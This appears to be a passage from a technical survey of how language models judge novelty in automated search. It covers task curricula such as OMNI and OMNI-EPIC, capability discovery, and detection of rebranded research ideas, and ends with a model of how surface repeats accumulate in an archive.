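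How far the error rates above apply to novelty depends on what counts as new. Renaming a variable or adding an unused value produces a surface variant for almost any purpose, so a model that calls such a copy inequivalent would probably also wrongly call it novel. EquiBench's CUDA programs are less clear because they compute the same results but are restructured with the aim of running faster, and a search for fast programs should accept a version that runs in half the time. Independently written contest solutions may use different algorithms, so some of o4-mini's wrong "inequivalent" answers would be correct verdicts of novelty for an archive of algorithms. They would still be errors if the archive compared programs only by their results.

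Equivalence also depends on which inputs are allowed. One program might add the whole numbers from 1 to n with a loop, while another uses the formula n(n + 1)/2. They agree for every positive n, but for n = −2 the loop never runs and gives 0, while the formula gives 1. The second program is a repeat of the first only if the task excludes negative numbers.

Sun and colleagues included the problem description, which answers such questions, but ShinkaEvolve's code prompt omits it. For tasks other than coding, *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* adapted the prompt to include the task and the score the search tries to maximise. This helps the judge decide which differences matter, though the adapted prompt still tells it to count any variation that could plausibly change the score.

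## Language-model verdicts on tasks

Whether two training tasks are the same depends on what the agent has to learn from each. OMNI, the 2023 study whose game tasks served as examples above, ran an early controlled test. Zhang and colleagues listed tasks, decided in advance which were repeats, and measured how much an agent learned when a language model chose which tasks were worth practising.

### How OMNI uses a verdict

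In the game Crafter, the agent sees the area around it and the words of its current task, and earns a reward for completing the task. Zhang and colleagues removed the survival part of the game and kept 15 tasks, such as collecting wood and making an iron pickaxe, which they counted as interesting. They then added 90 tasks that repeat one of these a set number of times, such as "collect 2 wood", and counted them as boring. They also added 1,023 tasks that the agent always failed, to represent tasks far beyond its ability.

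Without a judge, the system picks tasks by learning progress, meaning how fast the agent's success rate is changing:

LP = |f(p_recent) − f(p_gradual)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (0.8p + 0.1)

Here p_recent is a running average of the success rate, and p_gradual is a smoother average that lags behind it. The function f magnifies changes at low success rates, so a rise from 0 to 10% counts as 0.5, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as only about 0.03. The system soon ignores the impossible tasks because they never show progress. But when an agent fails at "collect 7 wood" at first and then improves, that counts as progress, so tasks that repeat earlier ones with a different number take up practice time.

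OMNI adds a verdict from GPT-3, which it updates during training:

1. The system takes the unlabelled task with the highest success rate and labels it interesting.
2. It shows GPT-3 all the tasks labelled interesting so far and asks which of the remaining ones are interesting. The others get the label boring.
3. It repeats these steps until every task has a label.
4. It multiplies the sampling weight of each boring task by 0.001.

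Suppose all 15 interesting tasks and all 90 repeats show equal learning progress. Without the verdicts, the agent spends 15/105 of its practice on interesting tasks, or about 14%. With correct verdicts, the share is 15/(15 + 90 × 0.001), or 99.4%.

Labelling a task boring is milder than rejecting it at a novelty gate, because the task stays on the list and a later round can relabel it. If GPT-3 doesn't label a repeat as boring, the repeat keeps its full weight. Once it has the highest success rate of the unlabelled tasks, the system labels it interesting without querying GPT-3.

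### Number repeats

Zhang and colleagues counted a task as learned if the agent succeeded at least 20% of the time. After 100 million steps, agents trained with OMNI had learned a median of 14 of the 15 interesting tasks over ten runs, compared with 9 for learning progress alone and 3 for random practice. OMNI's advantage over learning progress was statistically significant.

The OMNI agent also learned more of the full set of 105 achievable tasks, 82 compared with 55, even though it had hardly practised the repeats. Much of what it learned from the originals evidently carried over, which supports treating number repeats as surface variants for this agent.

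Zhang and colleagues also trained agents with an oracle, a set of hand-written labels that marked the 15 tasks as interesting and everything else as boring. The results were almost the same as with GPT-3, and almost none of the differences were statistically significant. This comparison doesn't give an error rate for individual verdicts, because a judge that mislabelled a few repeats might train the agent just as well.

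### Compounds and synonyms

Two further experiments kept the number repeats and each added another kind of variant. The first added compounds, which join two of the 15 tasks, as in "collect wood and make stone pickaxe". The second added versions with synonyms for the verbs, so that "gather wood", "harvest wood" and "collect wood" all had the same success condition. Each verb had five synonyms, which turned the 15 original tasks into 90 and the 90 repeats into 540.

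These runs lasted only 30 million steps, so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the main experiment. The table gives the median number of tasks learned.

| Variants added | Tasks counted | Learning progress alone | OMNI | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compounds | 15 interesting | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Compounds | All 210 achievable | 67 | 96 | 101 |
| Synonyms | 90 interesting | 53 | 66 | 66 |
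| Synonyms | All 630 achievable | 302 | 307 | 389 |

When the task list included compounds, GPT-3's verdicts brought most of the benefit of the hand-written labels. Zhang and colleagues also tried a judge that grouped tasks by their sentence embeddings and labelled a task boring if it shared a group with an interesting one. This judge worked as well as GPT-3 when the only variants were number repeats, but significantly worse with compounds. They suggest that an embedding may overrate "collect wood and stone" because it is longer than the other tasks, and underrate "collect coal" because it is phrased like "collect wood".

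In the synonym experiment, the oracle counted the synonyms of the 15 tasks as interesting, while GPT-3 labelled them all boring. GPT-3's label is right for someone who knows English, but the agent received its task as a set of unrelated word symbols, so each synonym gave it something to learn. The oracle's agent learned 82 more tasks overall, although both agents learned 66 of the interesting ones.

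Zhang and colleagues then told GPT-3 that the agent had no prior knowledge of language and saw synonymous tasks as completely different. GPT-3 now labelled the synonyms interesting, and the number of tasks learned rose from 307 to 393, about the same as with the oracle. GPT-3 had originally recognised that the tasks were the same, but the prompt had left out a fact about the agent that made the repeats useful. The same omission could affect any novelty gate whose prompt describes the tasks in detail but includes little about the agent that will attempt them.

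### Why the test was favourable

GPT-3's prompt contained three worked examples, each with tasks that differed only in number. In the first, the agent can already collect wood, and the example labels "collect wood", "collect 2 wood" and "collect 3 wood" as not interesting. The other two follow the same pattern with iron pickaxes and placed stones. A short script that deletes the number and compares the remaining words would give the same labels, so success on the main list is weak evidence of how GPT-3 would judge a kind of variant that was not in its prompt.

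The result was similar in a second game, BabyAI, with GPT-4 as the judge. Agents learned 8 tasks with OMNI and 4 with learning progress alone. GPT-4's prompt also included examples explaining that a recombination of familiar instructions isn't interesting.

The task list was fixed too. Zhang and colleagues made the variants by changing a number, joining two tasks or swapping a verb, whereas a model that invents tasks can change the setting, objects, wording and scoring at once. They also gave GPT-3 every task labelled interesting so far, so a retrieval step could not make it miss a repeat by leaving out the original.

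Nothing in Crafter adapted to the judge, but Zhang and colleagues warned that training a task generator to produce tasks the judge rates as interesting might stop the judge from being a good indicator of interest. They proposed updating the judge with human feedback.

Zhang and colleagues let GPT-4 invent tasks in a third environment, a simulated kitchen. Agents learned 13 tasks this way, compared with 2 when tasks were generated at random and selected by learning progress. Most of the random tasks were too hard, so the comparison is little evidence of whether GPT-4 can recognise repeats. In one example, the agent could already find an apple, a knife and a potato, and GPT-4 suggested slicing the potato, picking up the knife and finding the coffee machine. The last suggestion only changes the object, so it is a repeat by the standard they had used in BabyAI, where they treated "go to a blue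 ball" and "go to a red key" as the same task. But an agent that works from camera images may have to learn what a coffee machine looks like, so the suggestion may still have some value.

### OMNI-EPIC's second check

OMNI-EPIC writes new tasks for a simulated robot instead of drawing them from a fixed list. Claude 3 Opus proposes a task and then writes its environment in code, including the objects, the rewards and the test for success. Claude sees only a few archive entries when it proposes a task, so it can repeat one of the others. Faldor and colleagues therefore added a second check before training, the novelty gate described earlier, with GPT-4o as the judge.

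GPT-4o can approve a task without finding it new, because the prompt also lets it accept tasks that are entertaining, creative or surprising, useful by human standards, or not too easy for the robot. It can therefore approve a copy of an earlier task because the copy is still useful.

In the one training run that Faldor and colleagues describe in detail, the robot learned 16 tasks and failed at 6, and GPT-4o's novelty check rejected only one. We can't tell from that count alone whether Claude rarely repeated itself or GPT-4o was too lenient.

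Another experiment suggests that the second check approves some near-repeats. Faldor and colleagues stopped showing Claude the tasks that the robot had failed to learn and left the other settings unchanged. Claude then proposed similar tasks again, and the robot trained on them, so the check had apparently approved them. Some of the original failures came from badly written rewards or environments, so a second version with working code could still have been worthwhile.

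Faldor and colleagues' long run of 200 iterations has groups of similar tasks. In one group, the robot has to fetch something and bring it back, and the tasks differ in their setting, number of objects and time limit, which is three minutes in one and five in another. Faldor and colleagues present these as interesting variations that could make an agent more adaptable. In OMNI's Crafter experiments, however, a task that differed only in the number of objects counted as boring. We can't tell from the long run which view is right for this robot, because Faldor and colleagues skipped the training and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task.

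### When the description and the code disagree

When a task is written as code, the code may also fail to match the task's description. In the description of one task from the long run, the robot has to clear up a construction site while a bulldozer pushes piles of dirt around and an excavator swings its arm. In the code, the bulldozer is a sliding box, the excavator is a ball moving in a circle, and there are no piles of dirt. The robot "picks up" a brick by touching it. A judge that relied on the description would credit the task with features the robot never encounters.

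The opposite can happen too. Tasks 18 and 19 in the run with training have almost the same description. In both, the robot must push a two-metre, five-kilogram cube into a target zone on a flat area 50 metres square, with the cube and the zone at random positions. The stated differences are minor. In task 19, the robot also starts at a random position, and the attempt continues after the cube reaches the zone.

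The two tasks differ much more in their code than in their descriptions. Task 18 tests whether the cube is in the zone. Task 19 has a variable named as the cube's distance from the zone, but the function that sets it measures the robot's distance instead, so the robot can succeed by driving into the zone without moving the cube. This mistake makes task 19 a different and easier task, although its description reads like a surface variant of task 18. The archive entry also lists a pushing skill that the robot may not have.

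Tasks 18 and 19 show why anyone auditing an archive of coded tasks has to read the success test, or watch what a successful robot does, as well as read the description. They don't prove that GPT-4o gave a false-novel verdict. OMNI-EPIC also rewrites tasks that the robot fails to learn, so task 19 may be a second attempt at task 18 rather than a new proposal.

### Measures that repeat the judge's question

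Faldor and colleagues asked fifty people to watch videos of the robot and judge whether it had completed a task. The participants' answers agreed with the automatic success test 72.7% of the time. They didn't rate whether the task was new, so this figure can't be used as an accuracy rate for the second check.

The paper's measure of progress doesn't test the check either. An older measure, ANNECS, counts the tasks that are neither too easy nor too hard when the system creates them and that it eventually solves. Faldor and colleagues added the condition that a language model must find the task interesting compared with those already solved. For OMNI-EPIC, the two counts were identical, so the added condition excluded no tasks.

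The OMNI-EPIC paper takes this as a sign that the system kept producing interesting tasks. But every task in the count had already passed a similar model check before the system accepted it, so a second verdict would tend to repeat any mistake in the first. OMNI-EPIC also beat its simplified versions on the older measure, which doesn't use a model's verdict. That is better evidence that the whole system works, though it doesn't show that the solved tasks were distinct.

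Faldor and colleagues measured diversity by embedding each task, reducing the embeddings to two dimensions and counting the grid squares that contained at least one task. OMNI-EPIC filled significantly more squares than the versions without an archive or without any request for interesting tasks. But the embeddings came from the same model that finds the neighbours for the second check, so a reworded task embedded far enough from the original to be missed in retrieval can also land in a new square.

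### Automated Capability Discovery

Lu and colleagues built a system to map a language model's abilities. One model, called the scientist, writes tasks and also judges whether each one is new compared with its nearest neighbours. A second model, called the subject, attempts the tasks that pass.

This makes the admission rates hard to interpret. The earlier 27% was for GPT-4o as scientist. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as scientist and GPT-4o still as subject, 2,873 tasks (about 57%) passed in the same number of generations. Lu and colleagues found that Sonnet's tasks covered most of the same areas and added more abstract and interdisciplinary ones, and the number of topic clusters rose from 25 to 46. So Sonnet probably proposed a wider range of tasks, but it may also have judged them more leniently, and part of the increase could be repeats. Having each model judge the other's proposals would help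 separate the effect of wider proposals from that of lenient judging.

GPT-4o still judged about 20% of its own proposals new at the end of the run. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the system still had more to find. But the rate would also be 20% if every late proposal were a surface variant and the judge wrongly passed one in five.

In the human survey, participants considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid, and their marking of the answers largely agreed with the automatic scoring (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement). Each participant saw a task's description, its instructions and the subject's answer, but not the neighbouring tasks, so two copies of a good task would both have passed.

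To audit novelty verdicts, people would need to see each sampled task beside its closest archive entries and know what the archive is for. The sample would also need to include rejected proposals, to find new tasks that were wrongly judged duplicates. People could miss a difference in the code just as a model can, so tests with [agents that attempt the tasks](#) would still be useful.

### Specifying the difference in advance

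A generator can also start with a specific change, so that the check can look for that change. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ProEvolve, which produces successive versions of a simulated online shop and an airline booking service for testing agents that use software tools. It represents each version as a graph whose points are kinds of data, such as a customer number or an order, and whose arrows show how a tool gets from one to another.

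A language model proposes one of three changes to the graph: adding a capability, adding a shortcut or removing something. Support for paying in instalments, for example, needs new data and new checkout tools. Li and colleagues distinguish such changes from surface-level ones. An earlier benchmark, ToolQA-D, used GPT-4 to alter the names, parameters and response formats of tools. These alterations test whether an agent can handle a new interface, but they give it no new capability.

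ProEvolve then checks that the changed graph is consistent, that the new code runs and passes its tests, and that it makes the intended change. The last check would be relevant to OMNI-EPIC's cube task, where the code ran but tested the wrong distance. In the shop, the process produced 200 versions and 3,000 tasks.

This approach avoids asking a model for a general impression of novelty, but someone still has to decide which changes count. For example, a shortcut may let an agent get a customer's purchase history with one tool instead of several. Only the steps differ, so someone interested in results would count the new version as a repeat, while someone studying how agents plan would count it as a new task. The method also needs an environment with clearly structured data and tools, which a robot's obstacle course or a writing task doesn't have in the same form.

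## Language-model verdicts on research ideas

A research idea is usually a page or two of prose, so a novelty judge has nothing to run and no success test to read. Because an idea is new only if nobody has published it, the judge also has to compare it with the scientific literature, which is much larger than one system's archive and too large to fit into a prompt.

### An old method under new terms

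In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) looked for surface variants of published work. They asked 13 language-technology researchers to assume that a generated document had an unacknowledged source, and to find it. Ten of the 50 documents were sample papers from Sakana AI's AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. The other 40 were proposals from a generator by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet reads papers on a topic, writes hundreds of short ideas and expands some of them.

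The experts scored each document from 1 (completely original) to 5. A score of 5 meant the method matched one or two earlier papers part for part, and a 4 meant much of it came from two or three papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the supposed sources' authors to confirm the high scores. Twelve documents (24%) kept a score of 4 or 5. The share was 36% when they also counted high-scoring documents whose source authors they couldn't reach.

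Only the seven documents with a confirmed score of 5 are clearly surface variants. The five with a confirmed score of 4 combine parts of several papers, and a combination of existing parts can be new.

One of the seven is "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", a proposal for estimating how unsure a language model is of an answer. Its method matches *Generating with Confidence*, a 2023 paper by Lin, Trivedi and Sun. Methods of this kind ask the model the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. Suppose two of three answers have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the third. *Generating with Confidence* records these numbers in a weighted adjacency matrix, a table of the similarity between every pair of answers. The proposal calls this a "resonance graph". A graph with weighted lines contains the same information as a table of those weights, so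 the new name adds nothing. The rest of the method also matches the 2023 paper step by step, and its authors confirmed the match.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto had published this proposal as a showcase example. On average, the experts in their study rated generated proposals as more novel than human ones, and they had not spotted this proposal's source. They were rating novelty and feasibility and had not been told to search for a source.

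A second case, the AI Scientist's paper "DualDiff", is less clear-cut, though it also received a confirmed 5. It describes an image-generation technique whose gating mechanism, which decides how much each branch contributes, is identical to one in an earlier paper. Its "diversity loss" closely resembles that paper's "diffusion prior loss". But its use of two resolutions resembles work by a different group, so the paper is partly a recombination.

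The 24% may be too high because Gupta and Pruthi told the experts that they expected to find plagiarism and asked them to concentrate on strong cases. Checking with the source authors corrected some of this, lowering four scores by two points or more. But the experts may have missed sources, which would make the true share higher. Nobody searched human-written proposals in the same way, so the study doesn't show that models repeat old work more often than people do.

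### Finding the original

The proposals in the study had already passed an automatic check. In Si, Yang and Hashimoto's generator, a model writes queries for the academic search engine Semantic Scholar, picks the ten most similar papers and compares the proposal with each. This step removes only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested whether copies go undetected because the search misses the original or because the model fails to recognise it. They had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals, then counted how many copies each model detected.

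| What the model received | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| The proposal and its source | 88.8% | 89.0% |
| The proposal and a literature search | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The proposal alone | 1.3% | 32.7% |

Most of the failures happened because the search missed the source. If Claude recognises a source 88.8% of the time when given one, a detection rate of 51.3% implies the search found the source for roughly 58% of proposals. GPT-4o's score without a search was probably higher because it had written the disguised versions.

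Two other tools did worse. OpenScholar, which searches 45 million papers, and Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they received. Turnitin looks for matching text, so it has little to find in a completely reworded copy.

Every proposal in this test was a copy, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. Some of the copies were also poorly disguised. One changed the name "impactful token analysis" to "dynamic sequence simulation" but kept the original's figures for memory, training time and computing savings, and Claude cited the match as evidence. A copy without those figures would have been harder to catch.

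A newer experiment suggests that a good judge can recognise most disguised papers when it is given the original. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, included the original among at most 20 papers for comparison, which in a real search someone would first have to find among millions. Their check, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into individual claims and compares each with claims from earlier work. It rejected 367 of 380 disguised papers (97%), but only 1.5% of a separate set of ideas that researchers later realised at least in part.

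### Known techniques under their usual names

A judge can also mistake an old idea for a new one when nobody has disguised it. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) asked the AI Scientist for ways to reduce the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products. They supplied two starting ideas, neither of which they considered entirely new, and the system generated ten more with GPT-4o. Its novelty check labelled all 12 ideas novel.

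One of the generated ideas was "micro-batching for energy-efficient SGD". SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is a standard way to train a model by adjusting it after each small batch of examples. Micro-batching, which Beel and colleagues describe as well established, divides those batches further. Another generated idea was hybrid matrix factorisation, also a known technique. One of the starting ideas was to use adaptive learning rates, which change the size of the adjustments during training. The ideas carried their usual names, so clever rewording can't explain the verdicts, though a defender of the check could say that saving energy is a new purpose for these techniques.

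Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword searches. The prompt in *The AI Scientist* (2024) has the model write a query, read the results and repeat until it decides that the idea is "novel" or "not novel". The prompt also includes the advice that a query works best if the model can recall the paper's exact title or its authors. Such queries help to confirm a suspected match but are of little use for finding a paper the model doesn't know. A general technique may also appear in hundreds of papers without being the subject of any title.

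### Judges that avoid "not novel"

Some judges are generous even when they have relevant papers in front of them. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) present RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They converted the reviewers' novelty scores to a five-point scale, where 1 means that every aspect of an idea already exists and 5 means that the idea is highly innovative.

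Seven models, including o3 and GPT-5, scored the 277 ideas in the test set. They received abstracts of the work each paper cited, about 25 on average. Reviewers had given 15 of the ideas the lowest score, but no model gave any of them that score. Most of the models' scores were 3 or 4.

The best models' scores differed from the reviewers' scores by 0.93 points on average. Always answering 3 would have given a slightly smaller average error on the same ideas, 0.86, because the reviewers' scores cluster in the middle.

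The models' explanations were much better than their scores. GPT-5 and o3 mentioned about 90% of the known elements that reviewers had pointed out. Disguise can't explain their scores, because they often recognised what was old in an idea and still gave it credit for novelty. However, the sample was only fifteen ideas, and the models saw only summaries of papers that the reviewers had read in full.

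*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found similarly generous verdicts on research questions. Its benchmark, RQ-Bench, contains 1,434 questions reconstructed from 746 computer-science papers. Models read the earlier work behind each paper and wrote five questions of their own. In 50 comparisons, two experts and two model judges decided whether the question reconstructed from the paper or GPT-5.5's best question was less obvious. The experts didn't know which was which.

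| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The experts found many generated questions narrow, often little more than a small change to one of the earlier papers. Suppose a paper tests a translation method on news articles. Whether the method also works on legal contracts is a real gap, but most readers of the paper could have asked about it. Such a question isn't a disguised copy, because it may still be unanswered.

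Embedding similarity didn't detect the narrowness of GPT-5.5's questions. On one measure, they had an average similarity of 0.59 to a single earlier paper, compared with 0.61 for the authors' questions. It worked better when Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the judges directly to rate how closely each question was tied to one source. Gemini rated the authors' question as less tied in 82% of comparisons, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. These ratings matched Expert 1's choices in 72–76% of cases but Expert 2's in only 46–50%, so narrowness explains Expert 1's preferences much better than Expert 2's.

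The judges rated generated questions more favorably when they saw them side by side with the authors' questions. Across the whole benchmark, both judges rated GPT-5.5's best question as less obvious than the authors' in 27.2% of cases when they scored the questions separately, and in 49.1% when they saw them together. Choosing the best of five generated questions favors GPT-5.5 over the single human question in both cases, so it can't explain the increase.

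Nonsense can also score high on novelty because it resembles little existing work. Arleo, in *Can AI tell if your research is actually new?*, describes a scoring tool that gave 0.70, or "moderately novel", to a fabricated paper with invented units and no data. A separate check for evidence and testable claims lowered the score to 0.40.

### How much the prompt matters

Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) show in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* that small changes to the prompt can reverse many verdicts. This makes a stricter threshold an unreliable correction for generous judges, since it relies on them being consistently generous.

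The labels came from reviews of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 extracted every passage in which a reviewer praised or disputed a paper's originality, and a human annotator agreed with it on 47 of 50 sampled passages. A paper counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted it with ratings in the top tenth of its research area. The less novel papers met the opposite conditions. This produced 154 novel and 145 less novel papers. The judges saw each paper as an abstract without the experimental results. For a second comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 154 ideas given only the research area.

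Six models served as judges. In the paired test, each had to choose the more novel of two ideas from the same area. It judged every pair six times, with the order reversed in half of them, and the idea it chose more often won. Sternlicht and colleagues tried several prompts, including these four:

- The standard prompt defined novelty and warned against crediting routine combinations of familiar methods.
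- A shorter version kept the definition but dropped the warning.
- The "reviewers" prompt stated that conference reviewers had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was the novel one.
- The "plain" prompt left out the reviewers and simply asked which idea was novel.

The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each judge chose the human idea over the generated one, with ties counted as errors.

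| Judge | Standard | No warning | Reviewers | Plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6 | 18.2 | 60.4 | 36.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0 | 48.1 | 92.2 | 58.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4 | 80.5 | 100.0 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0 | 53.2 | 79.2 | 56.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 81.8 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9 | 68.2 | 93.5 | 40.9 |

The largest difference is GPT-5.4's drop of 52.6 points, from 93.5% to 40.9%, when the prompt no longer mentioned the reviewers. Its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs. When the same edit was tested on only human papers, GPT-5.4 fell about 7 points and Claude Opus 4.6 fell 21. Someone who tested both judges only on human papers would therefore have chosen GPT-5.4 as the more stable one and missed its much larger drop on generated ideas.

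The high scores with the "reviewers" prompt may not mean that the judges got better at recognising novelty. Every correct answer in this test was a human idea, so a judge could succeed by choosing whichever abstract looked more like an accepted paper. To reduce differences in style, Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote all the ideas as short plans with a purpose and a method. The effect remained, and GPT-5.4's accuracy with the "plain" prompt fell further, to 22.1%. The judges may still have recognised the human ideas from their content, for example because those ideas were more specific.

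Without the warning against routine combinations, all six judges did worse on pairs with a generated idea, while results on human pairs changed little. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas more often combine known methods. Sonnet 4.5 called more than half of the pairs ties and chose the generated idea more often than the human one (29% against 18%). The edit also removed instructions against relying on hypothetical details and against favouring new methods over new analyses, so removing the warning may not account for the whole drop.

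A novelty gate usually judges one idea at a time, and in that setting the same edit had mixed effects. Sternlicht and colleagues asked judges to decide whether an idea was novel enough for a top conference, and scored them by the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. On the set with generated ideas, removing the warning raised Sonnet 4.5's score from 69.1 to 81.8 but lowered Opus 4.5's from 78.4 to 70.3, so a prompt that suits one model can harm another.

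They also tested a version of the AI Scientist's check with newer models. Judging by its scores, the check with GPT-5.4 accepted only about 23 of the 154 novel papers and almost none of the generated ideas. Beel and colleagues, by contrast, found that the check accepted everything with GPT-4o. The ideas also differed between the two tests, but the results suggest that the same procedure can be far too lenient with one model and far too strict with another.

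Unstable verdicts also affect claims that one idea generator is more original than another. When Sonnet 4.5 compared ideas from Opus 4.5 with ideas generated by Sonnet 4.5 itself, it chose the Opus idea in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and 66.9% with the "reviewers" prompt.

### Are the generated ideas really less novel?

No reviewer had assessed the generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues calculated accuracy by assuming that each idea was less novel than any of the 154 highly rated papers. They made this assumption more plausible by using an older model that had no access to the literature and wrote each idea in a single attempt.

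They also asked a computer-science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing where the ideas came from. Opus 4.6, the strongest judge, had got 25 of these pairs wrong, and the other five were controls it had got right. The professor chose the human idea in all 30 pairs and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

The 25 errors included all 21 that Opus 4.6 made on the main set with the standard prompt. So for every pair in that set, either Opus or the professor agreed with the assumed label. This supports the labels well, but one person's judgement isn't decisive, and the professor may have recognised the generated writing.

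The evidence that the judges' verdicts are unstable doesn't depend on the labels. If a judge picks a different idea from the same pair when the prompt changes, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. But these results don't measure how well the judges detect disguised copies, because nobody planted copies among the ideas, and a generated idea can be unoriginal without repeating any particular paper.

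### When retrieved papers mislead the judge

To help judges recognise old ideas, Sternlicht and colleagues gave them five abstracts of related papers for each idea, found with queries about the idea's main contributions. In the paired test, most judges' accuracy improved little or not at all, but one judge's rose by up to 16 points.

In one case, reading papers led GPT-5.4 to change a correct verdict to a wrong one. Sonnet 4.5 had proposed ChemoSense, a system that would learn about taste and smell from their links with images, language, sound and molecular structure. Without any papers, GPT-5.4 judged the proposal not novel because it broadly combined known components. It then received five papers on topics such as predicting smells from molecules, predicting tastes and matching pictures to recipes. None of them covered the whole proposal, so GPT-5.4 changed its verdict to "novel".

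The mistake is treating the lack of a complete match as evidence of novelty. Suppose an idea combines A, B and C, and each of the five retrieved papers covers only A, only B, or A with C. Someone may still have combined all three in a paper that wasn't retrieved. Even if nobody has, the combination may be obvious. The prompt probably encouraged this mistake by telling the judge to assess originality in relation to the papers provided.

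Retrieved papers can also produce the opposite error. One human idea combined two known ways of measuring the distance between probability distributions, and a reviewer had praised the combination. Without retrieved papers, GPT-5.4 recognised that the parts were old but judged the combination new. After receiving a paper on each part, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing parts.

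These examples show how retrieval can go wrong, but not how often. Retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts on single ideas into errors. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten of these, chosen because the judge had given the same answer in all three repeated calls. GPT-5.4's overall score still rose from 70.5 to 72.5, so retrieval must have corrected other mistakes.

A more thorough search didn't solve the problem. Sternlicht and colleagues gave a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a web-search tool with no limit on searches. It did about as well as GPT-5.4 with five abstracts and 11 points worse than Opus 4.6, at ten times the cost.

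This is consistent with the earlier finding that better search would catch more disguised copies. A judge that receives the source of a copy can compare the two methods step by step. But a routine combination may have no single source, so the judge has to decide whether a competent researcher would have thought of it anyway, and a longer list of papers can't settle that.

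## How surface variants accumulate during a search

A novelty judge's error rates apply to single verdicts. A search requires hundreds or thousands of verdicts, so even a judge that is usually right can fill an archive with repeats.

### The base rate

Let f be the share of proposals that are surface variants. Let a be the false-novel rate, meaning the share of those variants that the gate admits, and let b be the share of functionally new candidates that it admits. Out of N proposals, the gate admits faN variants and (1 − f)bN new candidates. Variants therefore make up this share of the admissions:

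share = fa / (fa + (1 − f)b)

Suppose 90% of proposals are surface variants (f = 0.9), and the judge admits 10% of variants (a = 0.1) and 90% of new proposals (b = 0.9). Out of 100 proposals, it admits 9 of the 90 variants and 9 of the 10 new ones. Half the admissions are therefore repeats, even though the judge is right 90% of the time on both kinds.

Those error rates are realistic. In CETBench, GPT-5.1 called 9.5% of the harmlessly edited copies inequivalent and detected 93.0% of the harmful changes. With f = 0.9, repeats would make up 48% of the admissions through a gate with those rates. The next table keeps a at 0.1 and b at 0.9 and changes only the generator.

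| Variants among proposals | Proposals admitted | Variants among admissions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 26% | 31% |
| 90% | 18% | 50% |
| 99% | 11% | 92% |

The admission rate can't fall below a, the 10% of surface variants that the judge accepts as new, and it approaches that floor as the search runs out of new ideas. Even when none are left, the search still adds an average of one entry for every ten proposals, so a growing archive isn't evidence that it is still finding new ideas.

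When f and b are both 0.9, the judge can admit only about one variant in 190 if repeats are to stay at 5% of admissions. Some judges meet this limit on easy material. Qwen3-235B was wrong on 0.31% of the short programs in SCRBench, and if its error rate was the same on both kinds of pair, about 3% of admissions would be repeats. With o3-mini's error rates on CUDA programs, 88% of admissions would be repeats.

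The value of a also depends on the setup, since changing the prompt alone can reverse many verdicts. Papers on new idea generators typically use their own improvised judges, as Sternlicht and colleagues point out, so an error rate measured in one system is a poor guide to the error rate in another.

f also changes during a run. When the archive holds one task, few proposals can repeat it, but by the time it holds a thousand, it already contains most of what the generator readily produces.

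The archive can also raise f because it supplies the generator's examples. Suppose an archive has 40 entries, made up of 31 distinct tasks and nine surface variants of one of them. A system that picks a random entry as its starting point, as OMNI-EPIC does, will pick that task or one of its variants a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% without the variants. If the resulting proposals tend to resemble that task, the next batch will contain more variants than the last.

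*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* provides some evidence that showing a model its earlier discoveries can narrow a search. In the paper's parallel runs, the model repeatedly improved the same starting solution without seeing its other attempts. In the sequential runs, the prompt included earlier discoveries. The parallel runs generally produced more varied candidates, while candidates in the sequential runs became less varied over time. The paper suggests that the examples in the prompt reinforce one pattern. However, sequential runs also select high-scoring parents more often, which would narrow the search even if the model didn't imitate the examples.

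### Repeated attempts

A generator that tends towards an idea will propose it more than once. If each surface variant has an independent 10% chance of passing the novelty gate, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. Some systems, such as CUCo, ask for a replacement whenever the gate rejects a candidate, which gives a recurring idea more chances to pass.

The attempts aren't independent, because a judge's mistakes depend partly on the idea. Suppose one idea in five is easy to disguise and its variants pass half the time, while variants of the other four never pass. The average false-novel rate is still 10%, but the chance that at least one of 20 variants of a randomly chosen idea passes is only about 20%.

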